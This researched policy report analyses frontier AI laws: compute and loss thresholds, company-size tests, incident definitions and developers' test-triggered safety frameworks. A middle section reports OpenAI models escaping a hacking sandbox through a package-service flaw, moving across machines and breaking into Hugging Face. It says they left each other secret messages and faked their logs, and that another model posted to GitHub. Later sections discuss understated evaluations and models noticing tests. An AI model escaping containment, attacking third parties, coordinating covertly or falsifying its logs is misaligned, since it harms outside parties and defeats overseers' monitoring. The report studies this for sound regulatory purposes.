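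| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss therefore suggests a model's minimum capability, and further training can raise its capability well above that. The scores are not perfectly comparable because the companies tested the models with different settings, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

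Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to change how companies train. Since they could not improve pretraining beyond the limit, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps starting from smaller models. This could be less safe, because rewarding a model for results can teach it to get them in ways its developer did not want. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Japanese carmakers responded to weight-based fuel-economy targets by making cars heavier, and a limit on loss might likewise push companies toward something worse than what it restricts.

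Nobody has observed developers shifting effort to reinforcement learning in response to a limit on training compute, because no such limit is in force. Such a shift would also be hard to attribute to a limit. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 came without one, so a developer that put still more effort into reinforcement learning after agreeing to a limit might have done so anyway.

Companies could also manipulate the measured loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an absurd example. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss, because it would give no probability to any text containing one, yet could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick but might miss subtler ones, so Larsen and colleagues think auditors may need to read the training code and data and try to draw out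 abilities that a company has deliberately hidden.

Even honest figures from two companies may not be comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 1.2 per word. If one company uses 1.2 tokens per word and the other 1.5, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. The second model would look better and reach a common limit sooner.

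Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal if an independent body administers it. They think such a body could fairly easily test every company's models on the same text. They consider the limit incomplete because it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but not harmful, and think companies could add other measures later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so capabilities could jump quickly if the limit ended or a company broke it. Kaplan also supports sharing loss data, but would base limits on tests of the finished model, on whether it can evade monitoring, and on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

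### Is compute still useful as a first filter?

Better algorithms can make a model more capable without raising its training compute, while more reinforcement learning can do so without lowering its pretraining loss. Compute is the better measure for reinforcement learning because a threshold can count the compute it uses. California's definition already includes compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other significant changes to an earlier model, and the explanatory text of the AI Act takes a similar approach. The Transformer essay suggested counting reinforcement learning compute in 2024, when OpenAI's o1 first raised the problem.

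Counting more kinds of training doesn't solve the efficiency problem, and developers can still gain capability from sources outside the count, such as existing models or extra computing when a model answers a question. The Center for Data Innovation concludes that equally capable models may face different rules. It also warns that a threshold can cover too many models. Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030, and many of them may be far less dangerous than lawmakers feared. The same threshold can still miss a small, efficient model that is more capable than most of those it covers.

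Defenders mostly accept these errors and argue that the alternatives are worse. Without a first filter, regulators would need to test every new model for dangerous capabilities, and Transformer argued that the cost would ruin many startups while large companies could absorb it. Transformer also considered cheating unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of being caught. That argument applies to false reporting, but a developer that trains a smaller model has nothing to lie about. The argument about size also weakens as good models get cheaper to train.

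Anthropic's disclosure has not led the company to abandon compute. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and McCandlish wants other measures alongside a lower threshold. backslashN, writing on the LessWrong thread, feared that the disclosure was bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing centers, since dangerous models might need too little compute to be noticed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, and estimated that matching Anthropic's strongest model line would still take about 10^26 operations, even with the latest improvements.

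Lawmakers could also adjust the threshold over time, but it is unclear in which direction. Raising it would keep the rules focused on the few most advanced models, while lowering it would keep dangerous abilities covered as they come to require less compute. Kumar and Manning's relative threshold, which covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, would keep the number of newly covered models steady at around 15 a year. However, applying it would require knowing the size of the largest run, which its developer has strong commercial reasons to keep secret. Developers would also find it harder to plan around, because a rival's training run could change which of their own models are covered.

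## Which developers do company-size tests in frontier AI laws leave out?

A small company could in principle train a model that exceeds a compute threshold, and the fixed costs of compliance would be a heavy burden for it. American lawmakers have therefore added a second test based on company size. A developer that falls below either threshold avoids the heavier duties, even if its models are dangerous.

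### The thresholds in five texts

Three states have laws on the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else.

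Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. *US HB9925* (2026), LegiScan's tracking page for the bill, lists its referral to two House committees the day it was introduced and no later action. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before new members take their seats in January 2027. Anthropic (2026) made its own proposal, written mainly for the federal government, in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*.

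The table compares the five. Its sources are the copy of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws, titled *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner.

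| Text | Compute threshold | Size threshold | Affiliates | Duties below the size threshold | Extra duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Count | Short report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessments; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |
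| RAISE Act, New York | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Count | Same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Same, plus register and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
| SB 315, Illinois | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Count | Same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Same, plus register and, from 2028, pay for a yearly independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act, federal bill | Over 10^26 | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Count | Report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours | Large: safety framework, yearly audit, registration. Very large: also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
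| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Not mentioned | None | Safety framework, risk reports every six months, outside evaluation, security program, incident reports within 15 days |

Developers below the size threshold have light duties. In California, their short report lists their website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. They also must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

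It is unclear whether small developers face any consequences for ignoring these duties. New York's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers. The law firm O'Melveny likewise describes SB 53's penalties as applying to large developers. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let the government fine any frontier developer up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued.

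### A developer with $400 million in revenue

Suppose a company used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that is among the world's best at finding software flaws. It earned $400 million last year, all from AI, and $200 million over the two years before. It spent $600 million on AI development last year and $450 million over the two years before. It has no affiliates.

In California, this company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish the short report and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It does not have to write a safety framework, publish an assessment of whether the model could help attackers, or tell the state about risks from using the model internally. New York and Illinois would treat it the same way, and it would be exempt from Illinois's audit requirement.

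The FRONTIER Act would put the company in the large tier, because its revenue over three years is $600 million and its spending is $1.05 billion. It would need a framework, a yearly audit and a registration. Anthropic's proposal would impose no duties on the company, not even incident reporting, because its revenue is below $500 million and its yearly research spending is below $1 billion.

Small changes to the example give different results.

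| Change to the example | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Light duties | Large tier | No duties |
| It spent $1.2 billion last year | Light duties | Large tier | Full duties |
| It spent $1.2 billion last year and has never had any revenue | Light duties | Light duties | Full duties |
| A retail group with $10 billion in sales owns it | Heavier duties | Large tier | No duties |
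| Its largest model used 8 × 10^25 operations | No duties | No duties | No duties |

The retail group matters in the three states because their size tests count all affiliate revenue, including sales of shoes and furniture, while Anthropic's proposal counts only AI revenue. The company with no revenue stays out of the FRONTIER Act's large tier because the bill requires both revenue and spending, while Anthropic's proposal requires only one of the two.

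### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed focusing regulation on the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, instead of on each model that meets some technical test. One possible trigger for these rules is how much a company spends on AI research and development.

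Part of their argument is that many of the risks come from what a company does, such as how it uses unreleased models and how well it protects its research secrets from theft. A rule that applies when a model is released can miss these risks. Technical thresholds also go out of date as training methods change, whereas a company with a very large research budget is likely to stay near the frontier whichever methods it uses. Bank examiners similarly look at the management and controls of the whole bank.

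None of the five texts goes this far. The heavier state duties apply to the whole company, and the safety framework must cover internal use and governance, but only if the company trains a model above the compute threshold. A developer with $20 billion in revenue that trained each of its models with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under any of the three state laws. Anthropic's lower threshold would cover it, as would a test based only on spending.

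A test based only on company size would leave out a company with $400 million in revenue if lawmakers set the threshold too high. It might also cover a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on driver-assistance software but never builds a model that could help someone make a weapon.

### How easily can a company adjust its revenue or its spending?

New York's original RAISE Act covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million in total, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. The amended act instead uses California's revenue threshold. The change matters because companies have different reasons and opportunities to alter their spending and their revenue.

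Companies have little reason to hide revenue, because investors reward it, and outside auditors check the figures of any company that wants to go public. But companies have some discretion over what they record. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's models through a cloud company's online store, and the store keeps 20%. The developer is above the $500 million threshold if it records the full price, but below it if accounting rules treat the store as the seller, because it then records only $480 million. A developer could also delay a December contract until January, which might put off the heavier state duties by a year.

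Holding back actual sales makes less sense. If the heavier duties cost $5 million a year and the developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales, the duties cancel out the profit on $25 million of sales. Only a company whose sales would otherwise be between $500 million and $525 million gains by stopping at the $500 million threshold. A company whose revenue doubles every year passes through that range in less than a month.

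Research spending is easier to obscure. Companies rarely publish a separate figure for AI, and they have to decide how to divide the cost of chips that serve customers during the day and train models at night. The FRONTIER Act counts money whether the company deducts it at once or spreads it over several years, which addresses one way of understating the figure. It is less clear how the bill would treat computing that an investor supplies in exchange for shares. The investor's revenue and spending would not count unless the investor controlled the developer.

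The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation toward the $1 billion threshold. A developer that has spent $980 million over three years would enter the large tier by adding a $25 million security program. This penalizes investment in safety, but only for developers just below the threshold, most of which would soon cross it anyway. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by excluding security and evaluation spending from the total.

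Companies might also split up to avoid the tests. The state laws prevent this by counting affiliates under direct or indirect control. Anthropic's proposal does not mention affiliates, so a group might have one subsidiary train models for $900 million a year and another sell them for $2 billion. Neither would clearly meet the criteria, because the first spends too little and the second does not develop models. The FRONTIER Act does count affiliates but defines them only by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might not read it so narrowly.

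### Would a 10^25 threshold burden startups?

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually burden startups. Kumar and Manning do expect the number of models above that threshold to rise quickly.

Under the size test in Anthropic's proposal, a startup could train ten models above 10^25 operations and have no duties if it earned less than $500 million from AI and spent less than $1 billion a year on research. Anthropic's 2025 version had a lower revenue threshold. It applied to developers with $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending, according to *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, a report in the trade publication PPC Land.

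Some startups could still meet the spending criterion, since a new AI company can raise several billion dollars before it sells anything. But a company that can spend $1 billion a year can also afford to write a safety framework. Sacks's worry would be better founded if Congress adopted the lower compute threshold with no size test, as the European Union did in its AI Act.

The proposal adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation but apparently not the spending threshold. Over many years, it would cover somewhat smaller companies as prices rose, unless the agency reviewing the criteria each year corrected for this.

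### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

Critics argue that size tests leave out dangerous developers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he wrote that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The less strict law he signed a year later has the same focus and adds a revenue test for most of its duties.

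California's legislators knew that they were leaving some developers out. In SB 53's findings, they gave their aim as "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need further legislation. Starting this way is reasonable if legislators act before such a model appears. The FRONTIER Act would make that harder, because the federal regulator could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover a small company with an efficient and dangerous model.

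New York's law leaves out some small developers that an earlier version covered. That version, on the New York State Senate's website, counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had made it by distillation from another frontier model. Distillation means training a model, often a smaller one, on a more capable model's outputs, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. The definition in the amended act has no such clause, so a company with 40 staff that distills a leading model has no duties under the act unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

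Foreign developers are not exempt. The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Revenue earned abroad also counts toward the size test. But a state attorney general has little power to enforce the laws against a company with no staff, customers or assets in the United States, and abolishing the size test would not change that.

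Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download and run. The definitions in all five texts make no exception for them, but a revenue test favors developers that give their models away. An independent laboratory funded by donations could release a very capable model and never approach the $500 million revenue threshold. The effect is weaker for open-weight developers inside large companies. Alibaba publishes the open-weight Qwen models, and its online shopping business alone puts it far above the threshold, so it would face the heavier state duties for any Qwen model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

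Some companies would fall outside these laws even without a size test. For example, a company can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards with a small amount of extra training. It would not count as a frontier developer in California or New York, where the term covers only those who have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations themselves. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the RAISE Act also excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. New York separately exempts universities' academic research.

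### Do the thresholds protect incumbents?

The state laws place most of their fixed costs on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A rival with $50 million has to write a short report. The FRONTIER Act would reserve its most expensive duty, continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, for companies that have spent at least $10 billion over three years. These thresholds weaken the common argument that large developers support AI regulation because it keeps smaller rivals out, although earlier sections described how rules with high fixed costs can have that effect.

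The argument is stronger for companies about to cross the threshold. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so a legal duty to have one costs them little extra, whereas a growing company has to create one, publish it and follow it. If that costs $5 million a year, though, it would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, which is unlikely to decide whether the company can compete.

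The behavior of OpenAI and Anthropic does not suggest that they expected to benefit, since they would probably have agreed about the law if it clearly protected incumbents. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, while Anthropic has taken the other side. According to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), Public First Action, which receives substantial funding from Anthropic, gave more than $3 million to the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills. Wiener attributed the support to his having been the first American legislator to get an AI law passed.

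OpenAI changed its position in August 2026 and asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants developers to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported an expert's view that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, said smaller competitors might not be able to absorb the costs. OpenAI has described its own new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research".

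Whether this would protect OpenAI depends on which developers the new duties covered. If they covered only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, they would mostly affect OpenAI and its largest rivals. If they covered every frontier developer, the company with $400 million in revenue would have to pay for the same kind of monitoring as OpenAI. But a small developer's models can also escape and attack someone, so exempting small developers would be risky too.

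### The models that broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI made its request because of an incident the previous month. It had been testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. According to KQED, the models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

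The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and exploited it. They gained further privileges and moved from machine to machine in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. According to OpenAI, they reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, might have the answers to the test. They broke into its systems with the help of stolen credentials and reached a production database.

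Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026. The following week, OpenAI identified its models as the cause, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, a later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that the agents had also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 of them found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded.

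The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of that office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

### Which part of SB 53 left the incident out?

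The revenue test did not exclude OpenAI, which earns far more than $500 million. An analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also confirms that any frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its size. The definition of a critical safety incident, which lists four kinds, mostly determined what had to be reported.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
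|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No reported theft of weights and no injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A cyberattack without human oversight, which is the right type of conduct, but no reported harm on that scale |
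| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

According to KQED, the fourth kind does not apply because the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Here the behavior is deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. If the agents falsified their logs to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply. The state could reply that the attack did not show materially greater catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgment. The exclusion is sensible, because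 without it a developer that tested its models for deception would have to report each time a test elicited it.

The law became narrower shortly before it passed. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes last-minute amendments in September 2025 that protected whistleblowers only if they reported one of four kinds of incident, and notes that three of these require death or injury to have happened already. (The second kind can also involve property damage alone.)

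Lowering California's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would not have been enough to require a report, because nobody was injured and the damage was below $1 billion. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed the threshold, and it could have been an additional obstacle, since California requires reports only about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and OpenAI does not publish the figure for the models involved.

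New York and Illinois use the same four kinds of incident, so on California's reading the attack would not have been reportable there either. Anthropic's proposal would also count a loss of control only if it resulted in death or injury, though it would count theft of a model's weights without any injury. The FRONTIER Act treats any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack within 72 hours of learning enough to suspect it, if at least one of the models exceeded 10^26 operations.

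SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to change that definition without an annual prompt.

### Proposals to change the law

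OpenAI's request to California would fill part of this gap. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could defeat another organization's security controls and expose its confidential information.

The Hugging Face attack fits this description, but another incident that OpenAI disclosed the same week probably does not. KQED reports that an unreleased model escaped from a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the model did not break into GitHub or take anyone's data, OpenAI's wording would leave the incident out, even though the model had escaped its developer's control. A law that required developers to monitor for such conduct but not report it to the state would leave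 regulators as dependent on voluntary disclosure as they were in July.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack because several conditions could trigger its duties. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the flaw in OpenAI's sandbox, but one could have asked about the irregular activity OpenAI had detected as early as May.

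Since the attack, Wiener has focused less on the wording of SB 53 than on broader measures. Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026) reports that in September, Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws called on the leading companies to agree to pace development until safety research catches up, with independent verification. In November, after winning a seat in Congress, Wiener backed a strong federal regulator, mandatory testing and audits, and a required kill switch. Wiener opposes broad federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws.

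The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt state law on this subject. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws the clause targets. If Congress passed the bill in this form, the company with $400 million in revenue would gain duties that no state now imposes on it. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI development over three years would move from the heavier state duties to the bill's lightest tier.

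## Do safeguards triggered by test results discourage testing?

California requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but each developer writes its own. The best-known frameworks tie safeguards to test results, so a company that finds a dangerous ability in its model takes on extra work. It could avoid that work by testing badly or not at all. Some published results look understated, but developers have also applied safeguards before they had proof that a model needed them.

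### How a developer's framework works

A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model's developer must add safeguards. The developer tests its models and strengthens its safeguards if one has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, has four thresholds.

| Ability that crosses the threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
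|---|---|---|
| Helping someone with a basic science education make a known chemical or biological weapon | Keep at least its "ASL-3" safeguards | Show that individuals and small teams could not use the model to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon | Extend those safeguards to more uses and warn policymakers | Show the same for well-funded teams |
| Sabotaging an organization that relies heavily on the model | Report on abilities, monitoring and risk | Show that models will not carry out such sabotage |
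| Replacing researchers, or dramatically speeding up research | Fund ambitious security research, log and check critical development work, get an outside review | Show that neither state-backed attackers nor insiders could use the model to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include filters against dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass the filters, rewards for finding ways around them, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plan whatever its rivals do, but says it cannot commit by itself to the industry recommendations.

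OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version has two levels of danger. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development.

A developer can affect whether safeguards are triggered by choosing whether to test, how hard to push the model, how to read an unclear result, and whether to publish thresholds at all. Anthropic's policy limits the first choice by requiring a risk report every three to six months. It also requires a separate analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analyzed. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, much as the GDPR's 72-hour deadline starts when a firm becomes aware of a breach. A company that investigates slowly can therefore report late without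 breaking the rule.

### How hard to push the model

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because its developer gave it too little help or computing power. Elicitation is the effort a developer puts into drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic's earlier policy set numbers for this, such as using 1% of compute. If that means training compute, a model trained with 10^26 operations needs 10^24 operations of elicitation, which an auditor could check. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement to match the effort expected of potential attackers. The new requirement describes the danger better, since 1% may be too little, but outsiders would find it harder to check compliance.

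The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much a model's token budget affects its performance. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI let models use more and more tokens on each task and estimated their time horizons on hacking tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

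| What AISI measured | Token budgets compared | Change with the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of the best models, hacking | 2.5 million and 50 million | About 2 hours to 14 hours |
| Time horizon of one recent model, hacking | 2.5 million and 50 million | About 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Performance on software engineering tests | 1 million and 10 million | About 25% higher |
| Performance on mathematics and academic questions | 1 million and 5 million | About 22% higher |

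Suppose a framework required new safeguards once a model's time horizon reached eight hours. The same model would be far below that threshold when tested with the smaller budget and well above it when tested with the larger one. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the best models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, new models would take about 13 months to match the increase that came from using the larger budget.

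Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first, because an agent needs more compute for tasks that take a person longer. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into one of its simulated networks, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Around 8% of the institute's smaller hacking tasks needed at least 10 million. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a company that keeps the same budget from year to year will underestimate its models' abilities by a growing amount. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI expects extra tokens to help most where a model can check its own work, as it can with code.

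These results don't show that anyone kept budgets low on purpose. AISI had used the 2.5-million-token limit, and it had no commercial reason to make models look weak. But a developer that wanted a low score could choose an ordinary budget and point out that other testers used the same one. There seems to be no public case of a developer doing this, though detecting it would take internal records or a second tester with a larger budget.

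Pushing a model hard in tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI had turned off its models' cyber filters to measure their hacking ability when the models broke out and attacked Hugging Face. A developer that left the filters on would have learned less, but might have avoided such an incident. Models may also perform differently when they detect a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that Anthropic's models notice evaluations more often than the company believes and have stronger hidden abilities.

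Sometimes the tests are too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of information Anthropic had shared. When a model solves most of the available tests, someone has to pay for harder ones or use judgment to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

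### Reading an unclear result

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers a more direct trigger, a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm. Other industries use such limits. Under American aviation rules, for instance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the paper warns that it may also create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

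A made-up example shows how easily a company could understate its risk. Suppose it estimates the yearly chance that terrorists use its model in a major attack by multiplying four probabilities. It puts the chance that a group tries at 10%, that it gets past the filters at 20%, that the model supplies the missing knowledge at 10%, and that the attack then succeeds at 25%. The result is 0.05%, but it falls to about 0.02% if the company lowers each figure by a fifth. With a limit of 0.03%, the company could not release the model under the first estimate but could under the second, although none of the four changes looks unreasonable. Researchers caught banks understating their risks by comparing forecasts with actual loan defaults. If large AI disasters are as rare as we hope, there will be too few to check these estimates in the same way.

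For this reason, among others, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then rely on those thresholds for decisions. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants generally shared the concern about bias, agreeing that AI companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below risk thresholds. The survey is evidence of what experts expect, and many of them had no inside knowledge of what companies do.

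Capability thresholds reduce the room for judgment but don't eliminate it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from Anthropic's tests of whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could replace rare weapons specialists. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Yet no submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what result would have changed its decision.

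The clearest documented error in a company's favor is small. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, partly because of a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report that May and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk. It agreed with the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests. The miscount may have been an honest mistake, and METR found it because Anthropic had let an outsider see the material.

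### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic has repeatedly accepted safeguards that its test results did not clearly require. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, but said it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed a release only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. Under that rule, a company that tested too little to show its model was safely below the threshold would, at least on paper, have to add the safeguards.

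The rule also gave developers a reason to prepare, because a developer that expected its next model to cross a threshold had to build the safeguards in advance or delay the release. Anthropic describes this kind of pressure as a past success of its policy.

Still, Anthropic had some control over what the safeguards had to achieve. Eight days before the Opus 4 release, it changed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, so theft by a few employees would hardly affect the risk. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it was about to apply.

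Anthropic did something similar in 2026 with the higher threshold for new weapons. In September it released two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, that it judged to be below this threshold, one of them "with some uncertainty". It gave both the expanded biological safeguards it already used on Claude Fable 5, according to each model's *System Card* (2026). A company that applies the safeguards even to models below the threshold has little to gain from understating its test results.

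Anthropic acknowledges that the cyber filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests, which annoys paying customers. It reduces this problem by offering vetted organizations the same model with looser filters, under the name Mythos 5.1. It had also already built most of the filters for earlier models, and extending them to a new one is probably much cheaper than developing them was.

### When Anthropic decided that AI was speeding up its research

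A company can skip a biology test, but it can't easily avoid noticing how fast its own models are improving. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is therefore a good test of whether developers admit an inconvenient result. Anthropic would cross it by developing a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also cross the threshold if AI progress reached, or seemed likely to reach, twice its normal rate, provided that automation plausibly explained much of the increase and the trend seemed likely to lead to even faster progress.

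Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing normally improve models each year as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would, doubling the rate requires a yearly improvement equivalent to an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase.

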